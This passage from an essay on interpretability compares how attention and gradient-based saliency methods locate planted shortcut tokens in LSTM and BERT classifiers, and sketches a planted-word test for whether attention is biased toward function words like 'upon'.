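Gradient times input finds the single planted token every time in the LSTM but only 29% of the time in BERT. Gradient length is nearly perfect for BERT but misses about half the tokens in the LSTM's two harder tasks. Settings also affect the results. The score for integrated gradients on BERT's simplest task fell from 0.71 to 0.29 when the baseline was a vector of zeros instead of a mask. A comparison between attention and "gradients" can therefore mean opposite things depending on the model and the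 formula.

Bastings and Filippova had distinguished a model's sensitivity to a word, which the gradient measures, from the word's actual contribution, which gradient times input is meant to measure. That distinction fits poorly with the results for BERT, where gradient length was much better than gradient times input at finding these shortcuts.

Bastings and colleagues didn't test attention, but they mention an earlier experiment in which Zhou and colleagues tested it using words known to correlate with the label. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) uses attention as one part of a new method. The method identifies the attention heads most relevant to a shortcut, then combines their attention weights with their value and output matrices to score each token. This makes it closer to the combined methods than to a raw heat map. Its baselines are LIME and integrated gradients.

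### A planted test for function words

Tests with planted shortcuts could settle much of the dispute over function words, but only if the shortcuts are real function words. An invented token does not appear in pretraining, and exposure during pretraining may be one reason common tokens attract attention. Bastings and colleagues allow existing words as shortcuts, provided that the data contain no counterexamples. This condition is easy to meet for "upon", but meeting it for "of" would mean rewriting most of the texts.

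The test would also need cases where "upon" doesn't help predict the label. Otherwise, a method that always ranks "upon" first would get a perfect score.

| Planted word | Relation to the label | Correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| "upon" | Determines it | First |
| "upon" | Equally common with both labels | Low |
| "lantern" | Determines it | First |
| "lantern" | Equally common with both labels | Low |

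The two words, "upon" and "lantern", should occur equally often and in similar positions. If attention ranks a useless "upon" much higher than a useless "lantern", it has a bias toward function words that doesn't reflect the prediction. If it ranks a decisive "upon" lower than a decisive "lantern", it has a bias against function words. Before comparing the rankings, researchers would have to confirm that replacing the useless words leaves the predictions unchanged, since a classifier can learn an accidental preference.

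Some texts should also place a neutral preposition beside the decisive noun, to test whether attention gives the preposition weight for information it received from the noun. Every method should explain the same classifiers over several training runs, as in a fair deletion test. Bastings and colleagues reported only one run.

Even a method that scores perfectly on planted words may rank the words of an ordinary review badly, because a planted word decides the label by itself, while the evidence in a real review is usually spread over many words.
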